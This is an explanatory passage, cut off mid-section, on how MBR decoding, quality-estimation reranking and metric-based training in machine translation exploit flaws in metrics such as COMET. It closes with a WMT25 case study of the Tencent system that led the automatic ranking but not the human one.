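A metric can affect a system's output even if the system was never trained on it. The system generates several translations of a sentence, and the metric is used to choose which one the user sees. This doesn't change the system's weights, so the system cannot learn to produce the same high-scoring text for every input. But the selection still favours translations that the metric overrates, and human ratings show that metrics often overstate the resulting gains.

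### Two ways to choose

Most translation systems look for a translation that they assign a high probability. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word at every step. Beam search keeps several partial translations and returns the most probable complete one it finds. But probable translations are not always good. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search produced the literal "with announcement", with a log-probability of −2.8. A human translator wrote "predictably", and the same system gave that version −18.1.

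Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks instead for the translation that would score best, on average, against all the translations that people might write. Nobody has those translations, so samples from the system stand in for them as pseudo-references. Let u(h, y) be the score that a metric gives candidate h when y is the reference. From a set of candidates H and a set of pseudo-references Y, MBR decoding picks

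the h in H that maximises (1/|Y|) × the sum, over all y in Y, of u(h, y).

Usually the same samples serve as both H and Y. Quality estimation (QE) reranking is simpler: the candidate with the highest QE score wins.

Suppose that a system translates "Der Zug fährt um neun Uhr ab" three times. The scores here are invented:

| Candidate | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Average | QE score |
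|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The train leaves at nine. | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| B. The train departs at nine. | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| C. The train leaves at five. | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

MBR decoding picks A, which has the most in common with the other candidates. QE reranking picks C because the QE metric happens to overrate it. MBR decoding avoids C because the two correct samples outnumber the wrong one, but this only works if the metric is sensitive to the difference between nine and five. If the metric ignored numbers, A and C would get identical average scores, and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

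QE reranking is best-of-n sampling with a QE metric as the proxy. MBR decoding also selects one of n samples, but each candidate's score depends on which other samples the system drew. Both methods stay fairly close to the original system because selection can multiply a translation's probability by at most n. A translation that the system produces once in a million attempts will therefore still be rare among the selected translations.

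MBR decoding takes much more computation than reranking. With 1,000 samples, it requires a million metric scores for every source sentence, compared with 1,000 for reranking. Freitag and colleagues found that comparing each of the 1,000 candidates with only five pseudo-references still gave much higher BLEURT scores than beam search.

The metric's faults carry over to the translations. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) found that MBR decoding still produced translations that were too short and overused common words, and traced both tendencies to the metrics.

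### Wrong numbers and misspelt names

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used this problem to diagnose weaknesses in COMET. COMET was trained on ratings of finished translations, mostly the output of beam search. Random samples contain a wider range of mistakes, so any that COMET fails to penalise should appear in the translations it selects. Amrhein and Sennrich trained systems to translate between German and English, drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction, and read the translations selected with COMET.

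Many of these translations had the wrong number or name. In one sentence, a musician leaves a band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET gives the year as 1980. In another, the Algerian president Tebboune becomes "Tebboene". Most of the samples usually had the correct version, so the voting failed in the way the train example suggests.

The researchers then measured the problem automatically by comparing the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the names of people with those in a human translation. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a translation omits or adds an item. chrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts words. One version of COMET was trained on direct assessments and the other on MQM ratings.

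| Method | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (direct assessment) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
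| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Some of the mismatches are harmless, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number errors by hand. About 4.5% of numbers were wrong in translations chosen with BLEU or chrF++, compared with 7.2% for the version of COMET trained on direct assessments and 16.6% for the one trained on MQM, even though MQM is the more careful protocol.

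A second test measured COMET's sensitivity directly. The researchers changed one item in a correct translation and recorded how far the translation's average score against the samples fell. Replacing a whole number with another lowered the score by about 0.05, while replacing an ordinary noun lowered it by about 0.33. Changes to nouns still mattered much more when human translations replaced the samples, so poor pseudo-references were not the main cause of the difference.

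An earlier test at WMT had suggested that COMET handled numbers well, because it mostly scored a correct human translation higher than a copy with the numbers swapped. But candidates in a real pool of samples differ in many ways at once, so one with the wrong year and a slightly better choice of nouns can beat one with the right year. A metric can pass a test that isolates an error and still give that error too little weight when it is used to choose between candidates.

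Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 examples with altered numbers and names to the 640,000 in its training data. They gave the altered translations lower scores, and the largest penalty worked best. It made COMET more sensitive to several kinds of error, but replacing a single digit still lowered the score much less than the same change to a noun. In decoding, the retrained COMET did better than the original in all four columns of the table (last row), but never as well as the better of BLEU and chrF++. Adding more artificial examples did not help.

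They suspect that the language model underlying COMET represents different numbers, and different rare names, in nearly the same way, which would be hard to undo with further training. Retraining also changed COMET's correlation with human judgements of whole systems by at most 0.006. The standard evaluation of metrics would therefore have shown little sign of either the fault or the partial repair. The study covers one metric and one pair of languages, and its translation systems were modest even for 2022.

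### Ratings by professional translators

Using a flawed metric to choose among samples may still give better translations than beam search. Freitag and colleagues were the first to use neural metrics for MBR decoding, and hired professional translators to judge the translations. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a system with 375 million parameters. The next table gives the English-to-German results. The MQM column gives the average number of error points, with 5 for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, so lower is better. YiSi is a metric that compares word vectors. The BLEURT column uses the newer of the two versions tested.

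| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Choosing translations with BLEURT removed about a fifth of the error points, a statistically significant improvement for both versions of the metric. With the newer version, major errors from terms that did not suit the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. From German to English, where beam search already made few errors, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

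BLEU fell by nearly nine points even though the translations improved, so a drop in word overlap doesn't prove that translations got worse. The selected translations were better than those from beam search, but BLEURT wrongly scored them above the human translation, which had less than a quarter as many error points.

MBR decoding can lower translation quality when the system is weaker. Freitag and colleagues repeated the method with a system of 93 million parameters and asked translators to rate the output from 0 to 6. BLEURT rose from 69.7 to 70.5, but the translators' rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger system, the same method had raised the rating from 4.47 to 4.67. A weak system's samples are both poor candidates and poor pseudo-references, and the researchers' tests suggest that the poor candidates reduce quality more.

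The other experiment applied QE reranking to the larger system's samples, using two versions of COMET that need no reference. Both QE scores rose, but the translators' ratings were 4.05 and 3.44, well below the 4.47 for beam search. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. Unlike MBR decoding, QE reranking does not penalise a sample that resembles none of the others.

### When greedy decoding is already good

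Three years later, in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested both methods on a much stronger system, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 samples for each source sentence and used many metrics to choose among them. Professional translators then marked the errors under the MQM protocol, in six language pairs with 400 source segments each.

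The translators did not generally find the translations chosen with a single metric better than Gemini's greedy output, but learned metrics scored them higher. This was expected for the metric used in the selection, since the translations were chosen for their high scores on it. But scores from other learned metrics, which were not used in the selection, also overstated the gain. These results show that the common precaution of decoding with one metric and evaluating with another is not enough.

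Kovacs and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier human evaluations to better greedy output. In the 2021 study, beam search translations had about two error points per sentence that MBR decoding could remove. When a system already translates well, there are fewer mistakes to fix, but the metric's own mistakes remain. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier study's weak result from German to English. However, the two studies also used different metrics, languages and numbers of samples, so they do not isolate the effect of the baseline.

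The evidence is stronger than a disagreement between metrics because trained translators made the final judgement on 2,400 source segments. However, it covers only one sample size, so it does not establish over-optimisation in the strict sense.

### Average ranks and smoothed scores

Combining several metrics was the one method that translators judged better than greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each metric, averaged each candidate's ranks and kept the one with the best average. Using ranks avoids the problem of different scales. In a plain average of MetricX and COMET scores, for example, MetricX would almost entirely determine the result because its range is much wider.

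Suppose four metrics rank 128 candidates. A translation that exploits a fault in one metric might come 1st, 60th, 65th and 70th, for an average rank of 49. A good translation that exploits no fault might come 5th, 7th, 8th and 12th, for an average of 8, so it is chosen. As with combined rewards in training, this works only if the metrics have different faults. It also takes a lot of computation, because MBR decoding with 128 samples needs more than 16,000 comparisons per sentence, and an ensemble repeats them for every metric that needs references.

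Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, look for a remedy for overfitting that uses only one metric. To test how widespread the problem is, they first generated 256 candidates per sentence with a 418-million-parameter English-to-German system and chose among them with BLEU, chrF, BLEURT, COMET and BERTScore in turn. Choosing with COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points over the baseline, BLEURT by 3.3 and CometKiwi by 4.9, but lowered BLEU by 0.5. Two other forms of MBR decoding gave a similar pattern.

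They also varied the number of pseudo-references, with the number of candidates fixed at 256. More pseudo-references generally improved the scores on every metric, including those not used to choose the translation. For example, when they chose translations with chrF, going from 4 to 256 pseudo-references raised COMET from 73.6 to 75.7. Extra pseudo-references make the average more accurate without giving more opportunity to exploit the metric, unlike extra candidates, which make the selection stronger.

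To remedy this, the researchers arrange the scores in a table with one row for each candidate and one column for each pseudo-reference. They then use singular value decomposition to break the table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each explains. Within a pattern, every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The researchers keep the first one, two or three patterns, discard the rest as noise, and choose the candidate with the highest average in the smoothed table.

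When BLEURT was used to choose translations, keeping one pattern lowered the BLEURT score from 61.1 to 60.1 but raised BLEU from 21.8 to 22.3 and slightly improved the other metrics. Keeping more patterns reduced the benefit. With COMET and two patterns, most scores, including the COMET score, rose by about 0.1. With BLEU, smoothing made the results slightly worse. These effects are small, and no human raters judged the translations.

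Smoothing may also be unable to remove the most serious faults, although it can remove erratic scores. If a metric overrates a candidate against every pseudo-reference, the candidate's whole row is too high, and smoothing keeps simple patterns like this. COMET's weak sensitivity to numbers is a consistent fault of this kind.

### How one metric distorts another

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) examine why evaluation with a second metric fails. They define metric interference as using the same metric, or a closely related one, to influence a system and later to evaluate it. The influence can be indirect, as when developers use a metric to select training data, or direct, as in MBR decoding.

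Using a metric indirectly, to select training data, did less damage. The researchers trained four copies of a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million. One copy was trained on a random selection, and the other three on the translations scored highest by CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX respectively. For English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection got the best score on that metric, so these three metrics could not be used to compare the selections fairly. But the filtered models scored higher than the random one on most metrics, including BLEU. The CometKiwi selection raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2.

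For MBR decoding, they drew 20 samples per sentence from Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. These are the English-to-Chinese results, and lower is better for this form of MetricX:

| Decoding | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
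| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Using COMET to choose translations raised the COMET score by more than a point. Other researchers have found that, between systems that have not used COMET, human raters favour the one with a lead of this size more than 90% of the time. Here, chrF fell by 3.5 points, while CometKiwi and MetricX scores improved. A developer who checked the result with CometKiwi or MetricX would have taken the improvement as independent confirmation.

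A minority of sentences caused the conflict between the average scores. Pombal and colleagues first compared greedy decoding in the 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Tower-v2. The larger model's gain is an ordinary improvement that COMET did not influence, and COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. They then compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding in the smaller model. The two metrics still moved together on about 63% of sentences, but on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET tended to rise.

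Decoding with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in much the same way, though less severely. The same shift appeared when COMET was compared with human scores from the 2024 WMT competition, where a system that had used COMET for MBR decoding gained more on COMET, relative to its human scores, than GPT-4 did. This comparison is less clean than the one between two ways of decoding with the same model, because the two systems differ in many other respects. But the competition's overall results fit the same pattern. The MBR system came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

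Language models that act as judges have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues used two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose Chinese-to-English translations. Higher is better in every column:

| Decoding | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Judge: Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
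| Judge: InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge's scores rose a lot when it was used to choose the translations and less when the other judge was used, while chrF and COMET scores fell. Both judges also scored the translations chosen with COMET above the greedy output, so they would not have been a neutral check on COMET. Without human ratings of these translations, nobody can tell how much of each gain reflected better translation.

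### Correcting the affected score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST. It estimates the score that the interfering metric would have given a translation if it had not helped to choose it. For COMET, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET, such as the greedy output of the same model.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
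3. Train a small model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. The researchers used a random forest, which averages many simple decision trees.
4. Apply this model to the translations chosen with COMET, and use its predictions in place of the real COMET scores.

Suppose translations with a certain combination of chrF, xCOMET and MetricX scores normally score 85 on COMET. If an MBR translation has the same combination but scores 89 on COMET, the method replaces the 89 with about 85. The method does not require human ratings.

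The researchers tested the correction on the 2024 WMT system that had used COMET. They paired this system with each competitor and measured how closely the confidence that one was better, based on a metric's scores, matched the confidence based on human ratings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Metric | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
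| Uncorrected COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| Average of scaled sentence scores | 0.819 | 0.676 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST came first in both columns, but its lead over uncorrected COMET was negligible when the affected system was compared with all competitors, and less than one percentage point when it was compared with the strongest ones. More surprisingly, MetricX ranked the affected system no more accurately than COMET did, even though MetricX had no direct part in choosing the translations. Replacing an affected metric with another good one therefore does not always make the evaluation more accurate.

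The choice of input metrics made more difference. Using only metrics that compare the translation with a human reference, and training on the output of all the other systems, raised the overall agreement to 0.866, compared with 0.846 for a simple average of the same metrics. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers compared many variants on the same competition data. More data would not fix two other weaknesses of the correction. Its inputs are related to COMET, so they are partly distorted too. And if COMET correctly detects an improvement that the other metrics miss, the correction removes the resulting gain in score.

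### Reranking up to 1,024 candidates

QE reranking did badly in the 2021 human evaluation, but the metrics and the translation systems have improved since. Tan, Mitani and colleagues tested it again in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), using Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. For each source sentence, they generated up to 1,024 translations and kept the one with the highest CometKiwi score. They evaluated the results with other metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human raters.

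For six pairs of widely used languages, scores on all the learned metrics kept improving up to 1,024 candidates. BLEU and chrF++ scores peaked between 16 and 32 candidates and then declined slightly. The human evaluation compared the settings with one candidate and 1,024 candidates. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 segments for each setting under the ESA protocol, and they gave the reference translations an average score of 73.5.

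| Model size (parameters) | Human score, 1 candidate | Human score, best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

This result seems to contradict Kovacs and colleagues, but the two studies used different baselines. The baseline here is a single random sample, drawn in a way that allows fairly improbable words, and such samples are usually worse than greedy output. The experiment shows that choosing the best of 1,024 samples is much better than taking one at random, but it does not show that reranking beats greedy decoding, which is what a developer needs to know. The gains were also smallest for the strongest models, as one would expect if better systems leave less to correct.

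With 50 segments per setting, the smaller differences are unreliable. With a single candidate, the 7-billion-parameter model scored below the 3-billion one, probably by chance. People judged only the two extremes, so the experiment cannot show whether quality peaked in between, as BLEU and chrF++ did.

Reranking also compared well with training on a similar metric. Tan and colleagues reproduced a method that trains a Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward. On English to Chinese, the trained 3-billion-parameter model scored below the ordinary Qwen model of the same size on all five metrics in their comparison. Choosing the best of eight samples from the ordinary model raised all five scores.

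The method failed on English to Icelandic, a language that most of these models handle poorly. As the number of candidates grew, chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest, while all the learned metrics continued to rise. Many of the chosen translations were partly or mostly in Chinese. For one sentence about the oversight of prisons, a single sample was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30. The best of 256 mixed Icelandic and Chinese and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80.

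Reranking can select such a mistake even if the system rarely makes it. If one sample in 200 is in Chinese, a set of 16 samples contains a Chinese translation about 8% of the time, and a set of 1,024 contains at least one more than 99% of the time. Reranking chooses a Chinese translation if the QE metric gives it the highest score. CometKiwi, like MetricX in the LLaMAX experiment, is not given the language the user asked for.

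A language check like WALAR's would be a simple remedy. Zouhar and colleagues recommend one for COMET, along with a comparison against BLEU or chrF. In the Icelandic experiment, chrF++ would have revealed the problem when scores on every learned metric improved.

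## The WMT25 system that led the automatic ranking

The 2025 WMT competition compared 60 translation systems, many of which had used automatic metrics in training or decoding. The organisers published an automatic ranking in August and a human one in November. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from the Chinese company Tencent, led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair. Human raters typically placed it about fourth among the machine systems.

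The main source is *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-six teams entered, and the organisers added 24 other systems, mostly general-purpose language models. The competition covered 31 language pairs, and people rated translations in 16 of them.

### How AUTORANK combined the metrics

The organisers' automatic ranking, AUTORANK, averaged five scores for most language pairs with a human reference translation. Three came from learned metrics: MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL, which can use a reference, and CometKiwi-XL, which estimates quality without one. The other two came from GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which assessed translations without a reference, using the GEMBA-ESA prompting method. For pairs without a human reference, the organisers left out CometKiwi-XL because MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL can also estimate quality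 without one. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where the reliability of the learned metrics is unknown, AUTORANK used only chrF++.

Because the metrics have different scales, the organisers first converted each system's score on each metric:

z = (system's score − median score) / (highest score − 25th percentile)

Suppose the median system scores 0.50 on a metric, the 25th percentile is 0.46 and the best system scores 0.64. The best system gets a z of 0.78, and a system with 0.57 gets 0.39. Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score stops one very poor system from compressing the differences between the others.

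AUTORANK then averaged the z values with equal weights and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got N, the number of systems. The score therefore shows how far a system was behind the leader, so 4.0 does not necessarily mean fourth place. On English to Chinese, the closest competitors that people also rated scored 4.0, which gave Shy-hunyuan-MT a clear lead.

The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank their output with quality estimation or MBR decoding. They released it only to help teams write their papers, and the human ranking would replace it. They averaged several metrics to reduce this bias, but noted that learned metrics tend to agree with one another and that some teams had used one of the averaged metrics,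 GEMBA-ESA, as a reward.

The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported that Tencent had taken the top spot in 30 of 31 language pairs. This was the automatic result, and 15 of the pairs had no human evaluation to confirm or correct it.

### The human ranking

There were too many systems for people to rate them all, so the organisers also used AUTORANK to choose which ones to include in the human evaluation. For each language pair, they took the eight highest-ranked constrained systems, meaning those with open weights and no more than 20 billion parameters, then added the highest-ranked of the remaining systems until they had about 18.

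Raters used the ESA protocol for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Under ESA, each passage received two scores from 0 to 100. The organisers had raters score about half of the test material, choosing the parts where the systems' translations differed most. They then ordered the systems by average score and used a statistical test on paired scores to give each system a range of ranks. A rank of 8–12, for example, means that the test could not separate the system from those in 8th to 12th place.

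The table shows six pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had a perfect AUTORANK of 1.0. The ranks include human translations. The Korean scores are MQM scores, where 0 is best.

| English to | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Its human score | Best other machine system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
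| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with human raters, reaching the top cluster of machine systems in 14 of the 16 language pairs. It ran with its reasoning mode on, and the organisers could not tell how much this helped. Shy-hunyuan-MT tied for first in two pairs, Korean and Italian.

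### How Tencent trained the system

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead in the automatic ranking may come from its training, which used GRPO with XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA judge based on the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the reward. AUTORANK includes a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL and two scores that use the GEMBA method.

The team's own paper, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describes the process in more detail. The team started with Tencent's Hunyuan-7B and continued its general training on large collections of translated and single-language text. They then fine-tuned it on translations, including some by stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3, and gave more weight to those that automatic metrics scored highly. Next came reinforcement learning with GRPO and a KL penalty. The reward was

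r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek-V3 score.

The weights are not enough to determine which component mattered most, because a component whose scores vary widely can dominate the others, and the paper does not give the scales of the scores.

Finally, the team trained a second model to improve on the first one's output. The first model generates five candidates for each source text, with different amounts of randomness. The second either selects one or writes a new translation based on all five. The team trained this second model with the same reward, so metrics influenced fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the final choice of translation.

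Zheng and colleagues take the high GPT-4.1 scores as a sign that the translations match human preferences. They say the system achieved an AUTORANK of 1.0 in all 31 directions, although their table gives 11.5 for Bhojpuri. More importantly, they report no scores for the model before reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot measure how much the reward raised each metric or how much it improved the translations.

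The individual metric scores in the organisers' preliminary report give some support to their explanation. In this table, higher is better in every row:

| Measure | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.5 | −6.2 | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.552 |
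| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Human raters | 87.1 | 88.7 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini for both languages, while both judges and the human raters scored Gemini higher. XCOMET was part of the reward, and the lead on MetricX and CometKiwi is consistent with metric interference. The learned metrics outweighed the judges because they supplied three of the five scores.

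Laniqo, which used MBR decoding and quality estimation, is a more extreme example of this pattern. On English to Czech it had the second-highest XCOMET score, 0.608, but people gave it 66.1, one of the lowest scores they gave any system. AUTORANK put it at only 8.8, partly because GPT-4.1 scored it 69.9. The judges therefore partly worked as the organisers had hoped. They may have been less effective against Shy-hunyuan-MT because that system had also trained on a language-model judge.

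Metric-based training and decoding do not always produce such a gap. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Algharb, an Alibaba system that also used reinforcement learning and MBR decoding. Its AUTORANK for English to Chinese was 4.2, but human raters placed it first, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT.

### Egyptian Arabic and other explanations

Shy-hunyuan-MT's score of 3.2 for Egyptian Arabic is weak evidence that the reward harmed the system, because the score is probably low for another reason. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect. Raters were told to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language. Nine of the 18 machine systems rated for Egyptian Arabic scored below 4, including the general-purpose models CommandR7B and AyaExpanse-8B,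 which the organisers had added themselves. The organisers do not say how often each system used the wrong variety.

Learned metrics tend to miss this mistake because their input does not specify the requested language. In a test by the organisers, CometKiwi-XL still scored untranslated source text well below reference translations, with averages of 0.23 and 0.55. Standard Arabic is harder to detect because it is a fluent, accurate translation into a closely related variety.

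The GEMBA-ESA prompt does name the target language, which seems to have helped. GPT-4.1's five highest-scoring systems for Egyptian Arabic were the five machine systems that people rated highest, though in a different order. But GPT-4.1 scored Shy-hunyuan-MT less than 10 points below Gemini, whereas human raters scored it 57 points below.

Metric-based optimisation may still have made the dialect problem worse. The organisers tested Command A as released, and Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, a version it had tuned for translation and combined with MBR decoding. For Egyptian Arabic, AUTORANK improved from 8.6 for the original to 4.1 for the tuned version, while the human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6.

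People rated both versions in eight language pairs. The tuned version had the better AUTORANK in all eight, but human raters clearly preferred it in only three. They clearly preferred the original in two and showed no significant preference in the other three. The versions differ in several ways, so this does not isolate the effect of the metrics, though it is a closer comparison than one between unrelated systems. The results suggest that AUTORANK exaggerated a benefit that appeared in only some language pairs.

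The automatic and human evaluations also used different material. The metrics scored each paragraph of about 100 words separately, while the raters saw whole documents. Most tests of the metrics' reliability use single sentences rather than paragraphs. For the speech portion of the test, the metrics compared translations with an automatic transcript that contained errors, but the raters could watch the video. A system that corrected a transcription error might therefore get a lower metric score but a higher human rating. These differences could change the order of the systems, but they do not readily explain why one system led the automatic ranking almost everywhere.

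The reliability of the human ratings varied between languages. For Egyptian Arabic, the three raters' scores on a shared set of passages had an average correlation of 0.96, probably in part because the dialect differs sharply from the standard language. For Japanese, which had 40 raters, it was 0.28. The Japanese result is therefore less certain than a rank of 8–12 might suggest, although averaging over hundreds of ratings removes much of the noise.

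### A strong system with an inflated rank

The human ratings also show that Shy-hunyuan-MT was very good for its size. It was in the winning cluster of constrained systems in 10 of the 16 pairs, more than any other entry. It also had a higher average rating than DeepSeek-V3 in 11 of the 14 language pairs where people rated both. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and had provided both training examples and part of the reward for Shy-hunyuan-MT. Training had evidently not just raised Shy-hunyuan-MT's scores from DeepSeek-V3 while leaving its translations worse than DeepSeek-V3's own.

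A further check on Serbian supports the same conclusion. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation re-examined 40 documents in nine versions, marking errors and unusually natural, idiomatic passages. Errors covered 5.8% of the words in Gemini's translations, 7.0% in Shy-hunyuan-MT's, 7.8% in the human translations and 8.3% in GPT-4.1's. Idiomatic passages covered 3.5% of the words in Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations and 1.0% in GPT-4.1's. This is one person's judgement of a small sample, but the results don't look like those of a system that has sacrificed quality for metric scores.

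For most languages, the results resemble a harmless gap more than over-optimisation in the strict sense. The metrics overstated how good the system was relative to its competitors, but there is no sign that its quality fell during training. A fall can't be ruled out, because people did not rate any earlier version. The training may have improved the translations, or the improvement may have come from the stronger models' examples and the second model's revisions. A developer choosing a system from AUTORANK alone would have picked a good one for most languages, though seldom the best, and would have made a serious mistake for Egyptian Arabic.

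### What changed in 2026

The organisers reduced the role of automatic metrics in their plans for the next competition (WMT, 2026). People would rate every entry except obviously broken ones, so metrics would no longer decide which systems they saw. If there were too many entries, the organisers might drop the weakest unconstrained ones. They also decided not to release a preliminary automatic ranking. This prevents a system from gaining attention by leading that ranking, as Tencent's did, but it also removes the simplest way to compare the automatic and human rankings from year to year.

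The human evaluation also changed. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, lists the organisers' findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". In a contrastive evaluation, raters judge several translations of the same text together. "Dynamic" refers to how the organisers distribute the raters' work, which was meant to make including every system affordable. Direct comparison may help raters notice small differences between good systems, and wider coverage gives systems that score poorly on metrics a chance to do well with people, though neither change makes the metrics more accurate.

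The organisers still recommended Tencent's system as a starting point for new constrained entries and provided a tutorial on fine-tuning it.

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's new system, which the team entered in 2026 without MBR decoding. Its training included reinforcement learning with a language-model judge as the reward. On the 2025 test material, the average GEMBA-ESA score barely changed after this step, going from 80.1 to 80.0. The step improved accuracy of meaning but made translations into a few low-resource languages worse, which the team attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. A short final round of DPO, aimed at the remaining problems, raised the average to 81.8. These are all automatic scores, so they cannot show whether human raters would see the same changes.

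The University of Amsterdam's team changed how its system chooses among candidates. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a round-robin vote in which candidates compete directly with one another, and reports that the results correlate much better with human judgements than those of standard metric-based selection. This correlation measures how well the method ranks candidates. Showing that the method also reduces metric bias would require comparing human ratings of the selected translations with the metrics' scores for them.

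## What the reward-model and translation cases share

Tencent's reward for Shy-hunyuan-MT included XCOMET but not MetricX or CometKiwi, yet all three metrics scored the system too highly. Similarly, a gold reward model can share the errors of the proxies it is used to evaluate. A simple model of scoring errors explains both cases, as well as gains that are real but smaller than the scores suggest.

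### Shared errors and a scorer's own errors

Suppose that a score has three parts:

score = quality + shared error + own error

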